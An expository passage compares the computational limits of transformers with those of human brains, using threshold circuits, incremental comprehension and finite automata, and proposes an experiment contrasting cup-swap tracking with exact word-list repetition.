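Futrell and Mahowald suggest in a note that human performance may ultimately have similar limits. They point out that researchers, including Wolfgang Maass in 1997, have used circuit complexity to describe what biologically realistic populations of neurons can compute. If people do have such limits, the limits of transformers would not automatically count against them as models of people.

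The simplest version of this comparison treats a neuron as a threshold gate, which fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a certain level. Suppose a neuron fires when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2. A MAJ gate can compute the same function with five input wires, two carrying x₁, one each carrying x₂ and x₃, and one always carrying a 1. At least three of the five wires carry a 1 exactly when the neuron fires. Constant-depth threshold circuits could simulate networks of such neurons if the networks always ran for the same fixed number of steps and their size grew only polynomially with the input length.

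However, the number of steps people take to process a text grows with its length. Futrell and Mahowald review evidence that comprehension is highly incremental, meaning that listeners process each word as soon as they can. If a neuron took 10 milliseconds per step and a listener heard three words a second, the brain would have about 33 steps for each word. A constant-depth limit might therefore apply to processing a single word but not to processing the whole text.

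In this respect, a brain is more like a recurrent network than a transformer. If it has a fixed number of neurons, each with finitely many states, it is a finite automaton, and finite automata can solve the S5 word problem.

The comparison is reversed for memory. Language models can look back at thousands of earlier words exactly, and Kodner and colleagues note that human working memory has nothing comparable. But listeners get more processing steps as a text gets longer, while a transformer has a fixed number. An experiment could test this difference. People should find it easier to follow one cup through a hundred swaps, shown one at a time, than to judge whether a list of a hundred random words is repeated exactly. The circuit bounds suggest that the word list would be easier for a transformer that answers in a single pass.
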